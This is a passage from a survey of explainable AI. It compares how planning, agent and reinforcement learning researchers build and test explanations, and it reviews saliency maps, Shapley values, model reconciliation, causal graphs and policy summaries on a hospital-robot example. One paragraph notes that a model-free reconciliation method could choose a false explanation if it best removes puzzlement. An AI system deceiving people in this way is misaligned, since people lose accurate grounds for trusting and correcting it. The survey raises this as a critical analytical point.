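The organisers also complained about how researchers test explanations on people. Abdul and colleagues had already noticed that research on intelligent and context-aware systems emphasised tests with real users, while research on interpretable machine learning and fairness mostly used standard datasets. Several later reviews let us put rough numbers on this.

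The largest literature study is *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025). They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests on people. The team read these and found that 128 included a human study. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had tested explanations on users.

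*Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) reviewed 25 reinforcement learning papers and found that 17 had no user testing. This sample is small compared with the more than 250 papers reviewed in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025).

| Review | Papers counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable or interpretable AI | 0.7% |
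| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from the 2017 reading list | 29% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 on agents and robots | 59% |

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, so the table doesn't show that agent researchers test explanations more than 80 times as often as everyone else. Suh and colleagues searched for a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". Their list didn't include "study" or "participants", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched. They also left out workshop papers.

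Another survey suggests how much this matters. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) did search for "user study" and "participant", and found 97 relevant papers in five years of just nine conferences. All of Scopus is unlikely to contain only 128. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That is fair as a general point, but Nauta's figure is nearly 30 times theirs. Leading conferences may publish more user studies than other outlets, so the share for the whole field probably lies between the two.

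The 59% for agents and robots has the opposite problem. Anjomshoae and colleagues included only systems that communicate an explanation, and many of their search terms came from research on human-robot interaction, where experiments with people are common. They read every paper they counted, whereas Suh and colleagues read only those that passed the keyword filter. The papers Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed are also older, with none from after 2018.

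The reinforcement learning figure is easier to compare with the 59%, because Wells and Bednarz also selected papers individually and the systems also act over time. The difference between 32% and 59% suggests that practice may vary within research on agents, depending on whether the agent learned its behaviour or had explicit goals. But the 32% is only eight papers out of 25, so two or three more user studies would raise it by about ten percentage points. The different selection rules could account for some of the remaining difference.

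Miller and colleagues' figure also comes from a very small sample. Of the 14 papers to which the question applied, four had tests based on human behaviour. Suh and colleagues cite the same scan as having found none, but the published table records four.

There seems to be no comparable figure for explainable planning. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes individual experiments on model reconciliation, which show that planning researchers test explanations on people, but not how often. The survey that found 97 papers with user studies doesn't provide this figure either, because its nine conferences include neither the main planning conference nor the main one on agents. A researcher who relied on the survey to learn how others run such tests could easily miss the planning experiments.

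A human study can also be too weak to show much. Suh and colleagues found 128 such studies, of which 13 didn't report how many people took part and some had only two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones. Anjomshoae and colleagues found that user studies of agents mostly used fairly simple scenarios. Not every paper needs a human study, however. Miller and colleagues accept indirect tests for methods at an early stage, and a developer can check without participants whether a saliency map reflects the network.

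## Why the subfields developed at different speeds

Machine learning researchers publish most of the work on explanation, but researchers on agents and robots seem to test their explanations on people more often. Planning researchers had an exact definition of a complete explanation by 2017. Research on explaining agents that learn from rewards is mostly newer, according to Baier and colleagues. The subfields developed unevenly in several ways, so there are probably several causes.

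### Money from DARPA

The first cause Baier and colleagues give is the explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. Baier and colleagues argue that the modern field takes much of its identity from this programme and the kinds of system it emphasised. Many early advances concerned classifiers and other systems that make one decision at a time, and researchers often overlooked sequential decision-making.

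The programme was large. A DARPA budget document from 2018 gives $11.1 million for the 2017 budget year. DARPA (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020, which brings the total to about $73 million before the final year. Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, told applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to expect eight to twelve teams with roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year, the top of that range. No comparable total seems to exist for research on explaining plans or BDI agents, so these figures don't show how much the money skewed the field.

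The claim about classifiers is only partly right. Gunning and Aha describe two problem areas in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest from video and other material, and an intelligence analyst decides which to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out simulated missions and explains its behaviour in a review afterwards, and an operator decides which missions to give it next. The autonomy task is close to the debriefing that Langley and colleagues imagined when they proposed explainable agency. Eleven teams chose between the two areas.

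| Problem area | Teams | Examples of test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Data analytics only | 5 | Questions about images and films, activities in cooking videos |
| Autonomy only | 3 | Strategy games, a simulated drone, mobile service robots |
| Both | 3 | Detecting pedestrians and playing an Atari game |

Six of the eleven teams therefore worked on agents that act over time. One, at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to create a new discipline of explainable reinforcement learning, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI* (Gunning, 2017). Another, at the Palo Alto Research Center, divided a drone's flight path into segments that its system could explain one at a time.

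The programme's preference for learned systems is much clearer. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), invited research in machine learning and human-computer interaction, on the grounds that the most critical and most opaque parts of AI systems are learned. DARPA cited Debrief and the Army training game among earlier systems that could explain themselves, but judged that such systems had cost too much to build and coped badly with the real world. Teams could explain an agent's planning modules, but the test problems were supposed to emphasise reinforcement learning. DARPA also discouraged applicants from relying on people to enter large amounts of knowledge by hand, as programmers usually do when they build planning models and BDI agents. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review that the programme funded,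 also describes the programme's specific focus as deep networks and machine learning.

DARPA may have responded to trends in the field as much as it shaped them. Its call cites LIME and earlier methods for visualising networks as promising work, so machine learning researchers were already developing explanations before the funding began. DARPA also said it funded several approaches to deep learning partly because deep learning was prominent. Baier and colleagues do not compare research before and after 2017 in a way that would separate DARPA's influence on the field from the field's influence on DARPA.

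The early results are also inconclusive. Gunning and Aha describe progress up to the first formal evaluations in autumn 2018, and most of it consists of demonstrations. In data analytics, a team at SRI International reported that its explanations substantially improved people's performance in initial studies, but the article gives no figures. In autonomy, a team at Oregon State University had run pilot studies of how people follow and explain an agent's decisions in a strategy game. By 2019, Assured Autonomy, a programme that grew out of this work, had a budget nearly as large as its parent programme's. DARPA was still paying for research on autonomous systems, but the aim was now to guarantee that learning systems would behave safely, not to explain them.

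If half the teams worked on agents but the early advances mostly concerned classifiers, something other than a lack of funding was slowing the work on agents.

### What each system contains

A planner can draw on an explicit model of its task, whereas a trained network may have no separate record of what its actions do. Baier and colleagues think each subfield chose its problems based on what information its systems made available and which problems seemed most pressing.

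At a 2024 seminar, researchers listed what they wanted to explain, and their lists fit this account. Baier and colleagues report that the planning group wanted to explain whether a plan is valid and whether the planning model is correct. The reinforcement learning group added the training examples that most influenced a decision, which a planner with a hand-written model doesn't have. The robotics group added sensor and motor failures.

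But an agent's developers often have more information than the agent itself contains. Many agents learn in a simulator, and a simulator is a kind of model. One group at the seminar pointed out that researchers can run a rejected plan in the simulator and watch why it turns out worse. Suppose a network that learned in a simulated hospital controls the delivery robot, and an engineer sends the simulated robot down the short corridor 1,000 times. If something blocks the corridor on 400 of those trips, the average time is

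(600 × 2 + 400 × 7) / 1,000 = 4.0 minutes,

against a cost of 3.5 for the long corridor. The engineer can now give the nurse a contrastive explanation without having found any number inside the network. However, the runs show only that the long corridor is the better choice in the simulator. The network may have chosen it for some other reason, such as a habit of turning left at the pharmacy, and in that case the explanation would be a rationalisation.

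Developers can also try to add the missing information during training. The Carnegie Mellon team worked on agents that learn a model of their task along with a policy, partly so that people could see the plans an agent was considering. Charles River Analytics probed a trained network by adding and removing concepts that people understand, then built a causal model from the effects.

The information available in each subfield's systems explains what kind of research it does, but does little to explain how much. BDI agents should be the easiest systems to explain because they contain ready-made beliefs and goals, yet there is still much less research on explaining them than on explaining neural networks. The most likely reason, which DARPA gave, is that the systems that were spreading and that people couldn't understand were built with machine learning.

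### Developers and end users

Developers are the main audience for feature attribution, so researchers in that area have concentrated on whether the scores are accurate. Researchers working on planning and BDI agents have put more of their effort into adapting explanations to the listener, such as a nurse.

The type of system doesn't determine who its explanations are for, though. DARPA made end users the target audience for all eleven teams, including those that worked on classifiers, and Gunning asked every team to pair a machine learning group with one in human-computer interaction. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning describes intelligence analysts who use AI to keep up with the volume of data but get no explanation of why it picked a particular image. These analysts aren't the classifier's developers, but they need to know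 whether to trust it.

Planning systems also have to be explained to their developers. At the 2024 seminar, the group on simulation wrote that a developer needs to investigate planning decisions thoroughly, with tools that may take skill to use, while an end user probably needs a summary of the key points. The planning group's list of things to explain included the search itself and the rules of thumb that guide it, which Fox and colleagues had thought almost useless to ordinary listeners. Audiences therefore differ within each subfield as well as between subfields. Unlike a division by subfield, this difference in audience can explain why two papers on the same planner have little in common.

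### The cost of a test

In its call, DARPA planned three levels of testing and estimated how often developers would use each. Developers could run automatic tests immediately and often, tests with paid online workers perhaps once a month, and tests in which people used the system for complex tasks once a year. A researcher who can rely on automatic tests gets many more chances to improve a method.

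Attribution suits automatic testing, because a computer can randomise a network's weights and check whether the attribution scores change. Testing explanations of behaviour over a long period usually requires people, and each judgement takes longer. If a participant needed 30 seconds to judge the explanation of a picture, and 15 minutes to watch a robot's delivery round and judge the explanation of what it did, an hour would produce 120 judgements about pictures or four about rounds.

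Participants may also be unable to tell whether the agent acted well. Most people can check the label on a picture of a cat. The seminar's evaluation group contrasted this sort of task with Go, where a famous move by the program AlphaGo first looked like a mistake and later proved brilliant. Although the rules of Go are fully known, even people who knew the game well did not understand all the ways to win it. If participants can't recognise a good decision, it is hard to test whether an explanation helped them recognise one.

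There are two problems with treating the cost of testing as the main cause. Planning researchers also have automatic tests, such as the computer-generated questions that Krarup and colleagues used. And researchers on agents and robots appear to run tests on people more often than machine learning researchers do, even though their tests should cost the most. Cost evidently hasn't stopped them from running these tests, but it may have limited how many methods they could try, which would be consistent with a subfield that has fewer papers and more user studies.

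Automatic tests also don't show whether explanations help people. Gunning and Aha insist that this is what matters, though they accept that automatic measurement would be convenient. Their framework covers satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance on a task and appropriate trust. It compares versions of the system with explanations, with partial explanations and without any, as well as a standard system that can't explain itself. By that standard, machine learning research moved quickly partly because it postponed the slower work of evaluating explanations with people.

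### Separate workshops

Researchers on each kind of system also have their own meetings. ICAPS, the main planning conference, has had a workshop on explainable planning since 2018. AAMAS, the main conference on agents, began a series on explainable and transparent agents in 2019. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has hosted workshops on human interpretability, and IJCAI, a general AI conference, started a series on explainable AI in 2017. Gunning and Aha's examples of recent workshops on explainable AI included conferences in machine learning, general AI and human-computer interaction, but none in planning or agents.

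A workshop affects research through its reviewers. A planning researcher who submits to the ICAPS workshop series can assume that its reviewers know what a precondition is and won't ask for a comparison with SHAP. This makes papers easier to write, but it also gives researchers less reason to read outside their subfield.

The dates suggest that the workshops resulted from the division more than they caused it. Fox and colleagues presented their case for explainable planning at the IJCAI workshop in 2017, a year before planners had their own series. Work on causal links goes back to around 1990, and work on explaining BDI agents to at least 2010. Researchers had separate methods first and set up separate meetings once enough people were using them. The meetings may still help keep the subfields apart, and the IJCAI series shows that a shared venue doesn't prevent separate ones from forming.

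### Two meanings of "goal"

In their report on the 2024 seminar, Baier and colleagues write that researchers in different areas had developed their terminology and concepts in isolation. An example soon came up in a group that included Pat Langley and Mark Keane. One view was that a reward function could contain the user's goal, as when a car earns more reward for driving faster, but some members held that goals are usually symbolic descriptions of classes of states.

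In the hospital robot example, the definition of "goal" determines whether the goal can explain the robot's choice of corridor. If the goal is the symbolic description "the medicine is at the ward", it can't explain the choice, because both corridors lead to a state that fits the description. A reward function can, because it scores each route by its total of minutes and battery penalty. The short corridor has a reward of −4.0 and the long one −3.5, so the robot has a reason to take the long one.

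Translating between a symbolic goal and a reward loses information in either direction. A researcher can turn the goal into a reward by giving the robot 1 point for any state in which the medicine is at the ward, but the robot would earn that point by either corridor. In the other direction, a goal such as "the medicine is at the ward within 4 minutes" includes time but leaves out the robot's half-minute trade-off against a low battery. Results don't transfer easily either. For example, the low ratings that Wang and colleagues found for goal-only explanations are weak evidence about explanations that cite a reward, because a reward can include a preference between routes.

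Differences in vocabulary are probably a minor cause of the subfields' uneven development. Planning and reinforcement learning share a standard way of describing a task, the Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, the chance of each result and the reward. Many planning researchers therefore already use rewards. The seminar's participants also agreed on a summary of sequential decision-making within a few days, although they did so by listing "goal, objective or reward" as alternatives.

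### Which causes a common definition could remove

A common definition could end the confusion over "goal" by giving its two meanings different names. It could also require researchers to state who an explanation is for, which would stop them from comparing a developer's tool with an answer for a nurse as if both served the same purpose. Both changes would help, but neither confusion did much to make one subfield develop faster than another.

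The stronger causes are the information that systems contain and the cost of testing. A shared definition can't add a blockage estimate to a network that lacks one, and it wouldn't make participants' time cheaper. It could influence future agents if it required a record of the options they considered and developers chose to comply. The seminar's evaluation group proposed a more direct remedy, a shared set of tasks, agents and evaluation methods that any researcher could use, though its members worried that people might start to chase high scores on it. Mueller and colleagues recommend that researchers report their participants, instructions and control conditions as fully as psychologists do. Both measures would make each expensive study useful to more people, and researchers could adopt the second without agreeing on what explainable agency is.

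Funders and conference committees could use a common definition, but they would still decide what to pay for and whom to invite. The DARPA programme comes closest to testing this. Its eleven teams shared one definition of explainable AI: a system that can explain its rationale to a person, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. They also shared an intended audience and a framework for measuring success. Their methods and test problems still ranged from highlighting parts of images to narrating a game. This suggests that researchers can share a definition and still work separately when their systems and tests differ. It isn't a clean test, though, because DARPA wanted a variety of methods and at first let the teams choose their own problems.

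Baier and colleagues want researchers to take a broader view, but they credit fragmentation with driving progress within individual subfields. Model reconciliation is a plausible example. By assuming an explicit planning model and a listener whose beliefs the planner knows, Chakraborti and colleagues could define a complete explanation exactly. This would have been much harder if the definition also had to cover networks with no explicit model. Such assumptions also make the method harder to use elsewhere, and Baier and colleagues note that very little work has applied model reconciliation to reinforcement learning. They don't measure the gain or the loss from specialisation, so there is about as much evidence that it sped up research as that it held research back.

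## What happens when explanation methods cross between subfields

Baier and colleagues argue that, in principle, no explanation method belongs only to the subfield that produced it. Reinforcement learning is a good test of this, because researchers have tried methods from machine learning, planning and the social sciences on agents that learn from rewards. Many of these agents choose actions with a neural network. Often the network also estimates each action's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the hospital robot, the long corridor has a value of −3.5 and the short one has a value of −4.0.

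### Saliency maps on game-playing agents

A saliency map needs little adjustment to work on an agent that plays video games, because the agent's network turns a picture of the screen into scores for the possible actions, much as a classifier turns a photograph into scores for labels. Researchers can blur or mask part of the screen and measure how much the action scores change. But people use an agent's map differently, watching it over many frames and forming a theory about what the agent is trying to do.

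In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test the claims they base on saliency maps. They collected 46 such claims about agents from a pool of 90 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted area to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three. Some claims would be difficult to test at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

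The team then tested three theories of this kind, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and rerun the agent. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which fitted a popular theory that agents learn to aim at such gaps. If that were right, the highlight should have followed the gap when the team moved the bricks sideways, but it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

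The other two theories concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The map highlighted the displayed score throughout, so the agent might have been using the score to find its way. The team froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed each time, usually because it died early, but the highlight on the score barely changed. The map also seemed to highlight enemies when they came close. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and highlighting was weak and its direction varied among enemies, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on the highlighting.

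These results are stronger evidence against the theories than against the maps. The agent played worse when the displayed score changed, so it depended on the score, as the map suggested, but the map didn't show how. Similarly, a map that highlighted the hospital robot's battery reading would not show the nurse whether a low battery made the robot more or less likely to choose the long corridor. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them. Bilodeau and colleagues give similar advice about classifiers, but following it for an agent requires an environment that researchers can edit.

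### Shapley values for a policy

Shapley values needed a more fundamental change. Several teams had run SHAP directly on an agent's policy or value estimates, but Beechey, Smith and Şimşek showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that the results could be unrelated to the agent's performance. A Shapley value measures the effect of hiding a feature. Hiding a feature from a classifier changes only its output, but hiding one from an agent may change its actions and therefore what happens to it next.

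A simplified version of the robot shows the difference. Suppose its battery is always low, and its estimate p of a blockage is 0.1 on half of all days and 0.4 on the other half. It has learned to take the short corridor when p is 0.1, at a cost of 2.5, and the long one when p is 0.4, at a cost of 3.5. Today p is 0.4. Because only p varies, its Shapley value is the difference between hiding it and showing it, but that difference can be measured in any of three quantities.

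| Quantity | Estimate hidden | Estimate shown | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the robot predicts | −3.0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability of taking the long corridor | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reward the robot can actually expect today | −3.75 | −3.5 | +0.25 |

In the first row, the prediction without the estimate is the average over both kinds of day. The −0.5 means only that today is worse than average, although it makes the estimate look harmful. In the last row, a robot that can't see the estimate picks each corridor half the time and takes 3.75 minutes on average. Seeing the estimate therefore saves it a quarter of a minute.

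Beechey and colleagues found that Shapley values can be misleading when applied to an agent's value estimates. In a grid where the best move is always north, the method gave −0.5 to a coordinate that the agent didn't need. In noughts and crosses, it gave zero to every square for an agent that always draws, even when the agent needed two of the squares to see that it had to block its opponent. Applying Shapley values to the policy avoids this error but doesn't show whether a feature affects the result. For example, when two routes are equally short, a road sign might determine whether an agent turns left or right without changing the result.

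They solved this by applying the same formula to the third quantity. When a feature is missing, the agent acts on the average of what it would do in all the situations it might be in, and the researchers measure the resulting reward. In two successive positions of a Minesweeper game, most of the credit went to one of the 16 squares, the only one that could reveal where the second mine was. In a taxi game, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger had a negative value. An agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location tended to drive towards the destination too early.

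As with classifiers, calculating exact Shapley values soon becomes impractical. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained networks to estimate them. In a code-breaking game with 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. The method also ran on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but they had no exact values to check those estimates against. They say that studies with users are still essential.

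The transfer worked once the team decided what to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), from the same group, covers all three rows of the table, under the names predictions, behaviour and outcomes. The nurse asked about behaviour, so an explanation of outcomes would not answer her question.

### Planning methods without a planning model

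Model reconciliation uses the planner's own model to correct the listener's picture of the task. This is difficult with a learned policy because the agent may have no explicit model and nobody knows the listener's. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) addressed the second problem in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*. They adapted the method to Markov decision processes, where a correction can concern the probability of a result or the size of a reward. They also distinguished explaining a whole policy from explaining behaviour that someone has just watched. Explaining observed behaviour is easier because the agent need not justify what it would have done in situations that never arose.

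In place of the listener's model, the team used a program that predicts which moves people will find puzzling. People read some facts about a warehouse robot, watched it work and marked each move that made no sense to them. A decision tree, which predicts by asking a series of simple questions, learned how the marks depended on the move and on the facts people had read. The robot can then choose the set of messages that minimises

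cost of the messages + α × number of moves the listener would still find puzzling,

where α sets how much a puzzling move matters compared with a longer explanation. This goes further than earlier systems that predicted surprise, because it also predicts which explanation will remove it. For the hospital robot, the tree might learn that nurses stop being puzzled when they hear that p is 0.4, but not when they hear about the battery. It does assume that all the nurses start with similar beliefs.

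The team tried this with 45 online workers and excluded seven who found nothing puzzling in the first run. The tree's predictions for the other 38 were 93.5% accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many moves people found puzzling. If 90% of the moves made sense to them, a tree that always predicted "makes sense" would be 90% accurate. More interestingly, the tree predicted that telling people fragile boxes need inspection would be enough to explain a detour. People could work out that this box must be fragile. The formal definition would have required a longer explanation.

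The change also removed a safeguard, the original definition's requirement that corrections agree with the planner's model. The new method checks only whether a message stops people being puzzled, and Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in it requires the messages to be true. If the list included a false message that the short corridor was closed, and that message worked best on nurses, the robot would choose it.

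*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) addresses the other obstacle, the lack of an explicit model. Its method needs only a simulator and a list of concepts that users supply, each with a classifier that detects whether the concept holds. Suppose the nurse suggests a shortcut through the kitchen, and the simulated robot gets stuck at the kitchen door. Three of her concepts are false at that moment: "door unlocked", "daytime" and "battery full". The program samples similar situations in which the robot does get through. In one it is night and in another the battery is low, so neither daytime nor a full battery can be necessary. That leaves the unlocked door as the missing precondition. If no concept survives, the program reports that the list is incomplete. When the alternative is possible but less efficient, a similar search finds which concepts make it so.

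The program identified the correct condition or cost in every test on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The team then had students play a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. After an illegal move, 23 of them read which condition was missing, while 25 saw a saliency map that highlighted the switch and other areas. Students who read the missing condition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw the map.

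This is a rare direct comparison between a method from planning and one from machine learning, but the task favoured the planning method. The players needed to learn a rule, and one group read it in words, while the maps showed what an agent would focus on. The researchers also made the plans and the alternatives by playing the games themselves, so the tests involved no learned policy. The explanations describe the rules of the game, so they would be the same for any agent, whatever its network computed.

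*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) comes closer to explaining what an agent has learned. Its method starts from the behaviour a person expected and looks for changes to the task that would explain why the agent behaved differently. Researchers had previously used such changes to speed up planning and learning. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) discusses model reconciliation for a reinforcement learning agent, but generates its explanations with existing saliency methods, which it acknowledges may not suit ordinary users. It also says that combining the vocabularies of planning and reinforcement learning could cause confusion, since reinforcement learning researchers mostly use "interpretability" as it is used in machine learning.

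### Causal graphs and simulated alternatives

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applied the findings of Miller's review about causes and contrasts by giving agents a causal graph. For an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, the graph links nine variables, such as the number of supply depots and the number of destroyed enemy units. Each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. The team drew the arrows by hand and used regression to estimate the size of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

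To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward, then reports only the action's immediate effect and the last variables before the reward. To answer a "why not" question, it compares the chain for the action the agent took with the chain for the one asked about, and reports where they differ. For example, its explanation for why the agent didn't build barracks was that supply depots were more desirable because the agent had too few of them, and that the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

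In the study, 120 people watched clips of the agent and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.9 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.2 |
| Relevant variables only | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

Only the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than the bottom two. Anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations seems to have learned very little. The scores hardly changed when the team gave no points for "I don't know". By that count, people with causal explanations predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions, and people without explanations predicted 4.2. Trust did not differ significantly. The causal explanations modestly improved people's predictions, not only their ratings.

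The graph describes how actions affect the game, but the agent's network may have chosen an action for another reason. Madumal and colleagues partly checked this by using the graph to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose movements are continuous, so the explanations would be much less reliable for the walker. The graph's hand-drawn arrows are another limitation, though *CausalXRL* (2026) shows that researchers are still working on causal graphs for learned agents.

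For a car in traffic, a fixed graph would be too large and would need constant revision. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced it with a simulator. Their program goes back to a moment before the car's action and simulates 100 ways events could have unfolded. It separates the runs in which the car took the action from those in which it didn't. Comparing the average rewards of the two groups shows what the car gained, such as a shorter journey. The program also finds which behaviour by other vehicles best predicts the action. It could explain, for instance, that the car changed lanes to save time because the vehicle in front was slowing down to turn.

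The causes agreed with experts' explanations in four driving scenarios. The team also asked 54 people to write explanations and 200 others to rate the best of these alongside the program's. When the program's explanations weren't marked, people rated them about 0.2 points higher than the human ones on a 5-point scale. When the program's were in bold, the difference was not significant. People who had already read the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more, but they had read both kinds, so the difference can't be credited to the program's explanations alone.

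Gyevnar and colleagues' method needs only a simulator, but they tested it on a car controlled by a planner that searches through possible futures, not on a learned policy. Their tests showed that causal explanation, which Madumal's team had used on learned agents, also works in planning.

### Reward decomposition and summaries of key moments

Researchers also developed methods specifically for learned policies. Reward decomposition splits the reward into meaningful parts, and the agent learns a separate value for each. If Q_c(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s for part c of the reward, the total value is

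Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

and the advantage of a over another action a′ on that part is

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, a′).

The hospital robot's reward has two parts, time and battery.

| Part of the reward | Long corridor | Short corridor | Advantage of the long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −3.0 | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| Battery | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | −3.5 | −4.0 | +0.5 |

The long corridor gains 1.0 on time and loses 0.5 on battery. The robot can say that it took the long corridor, despite the low battery, because that route is a minute quicker on average. This explanation is close to what the coffee program of Winikoff and colleagues would produce, but nobody has to write beliefs or preferences into the agent.

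The explanation would show the nurse that she and the robot disagree about time, but not that the blockage estimate is the reason. With her figures, the short corridor takes 2.5 minutes, so the long one scores −0.5 on time, whereas the robot scores it +1.0. The difference of 1.5 is exactly the Shapley value of the blockage estimate, so the two methods complement each other.

The main drawback is that someone has to divide the reward into parts before training. A robot that has learned only total values stores −3.5 and −4.0, which don't show how much of each is time and how much is battery. The simulations of Gyevnar and colleagues can avoid this problem if the simulator reports the parts of the reward separately, because the parts can then be compared after training.

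Summaries of key moments are meant for someone who wants to know what an agent is like in general. In 2018 Amir and Amir introduced a program called HIGHLIGHTS, which picks the moments when a wrong action would cost the agent most. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the importance of a situation s is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. The program shows short clips around the most important situations. The corridor choice has an importance of only 0.5. If a wrong turn near a staircase could cost the robot 60 minutes, the summary would show the staircase and probably leave out the corridors. The nurse would find out whether the robot is safe near stairs, but not why it went the long way today.

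In Amir and Amir's study, people watched highlights of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that these highlights helped people judge which agent was better more than clips chosen by other methods did. However, *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability can look the same if they act alike in the most important situations. A variant of HIGHLIGHTS selects more varied clips, which may help. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that how people infer a policy from examples depends on the context. Summaries can work better when the method for choosing examples matches how people use them.

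Neither method requires the other, so researchers can also combine them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does this to show the viewer both the reasons for individual choices and the agent's general behaviour.

### Whether any method is confined to its subfield

The claim by Baier and colleagues is probably true, but the words "in principle" make it weak. Researchers can apply almost any method to a new kind of agent if they can add whatever is missing, as they did with a hand-drawn causal graph, a set of concept classifiers and a simulator. A more informative question is whether the result still explains the agent.

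Saliency maps and Shapley values concern the network itself, because they need only its inputs and outputs. They crossed over easily, but people misread them until researchers worked out what the scores meant for an agent that acts over time. The planning methods usually explain the task instead. This may not matter much if the agent has learned the task well, since the reason the long corridor is better is also roughly why the robot learned to take it. But if the robot only has a habit of turning left at the pharmacy, the explanation would be a rationalisation. These methods are therefore most likely to mislead people when an agent has learned the wrong thing, which is when people most need an explanation.

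Baier and colleagues also list transfers they think are still missing, including summaries for long plans. A classical plan can have hundreds or thousands of steps, and most work on explaining plans assumes that the user can read them all. HIGHLIGHTS would need a measure of how much worse each alternative is, which a planner can compute by forcing the alternative and planning again. For a plan with 1,000 steps and three alternatives at each, that means planning 3,000 times, which would take more than three hours at 4 seconds each. If an alternative makes the goal impossible, there is no new plan to compare, so the program would need another way to rank that step.

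Planning may offer a less demanding solution. Saulières includes work by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati that summarises policies by landmarks, which are facts that must become true on every route to the goal. Having the medicine on board is a landmark for the hospital robot, but being in the long corridor isn't, because the short one also leads to the ward. A summary of landmarks would leave out the choice of corridor that puzzled the nurse, so she would still need a way to ask about it.

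The reverse transfer, applying model reconciliation to learned policies, is harder. The robot can correct the nurse's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 only if its network contains the 0.4 figure, and it may not. An engineer could take the figure from the simulator, but the explanation would then again be about the task.

Augmented reality, which overlays information on a view of the real world, should be easier to transfer. Robotics researchers have used it to explain what robots are doing, and Baier and colleagues suggest using it for agents without bodies. A hospital scheduling program, for example, could display its reasons next to the beds it has assigned. Using augmented reality changes how people receive an explanation and requires nothing new from the agent. Its absence outside robotics therefore fits Baier and colleagues' view that transfers are missing because very few researchers look at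 the whole field.

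## Language-model agents: self-reports, traces and faithfulness

A language-model agent falls within all three subfields, so a method from any of them can apply to it directly. Its main part is a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model writes its reasoning and a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final answer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as the dominant kind of AI agent today.

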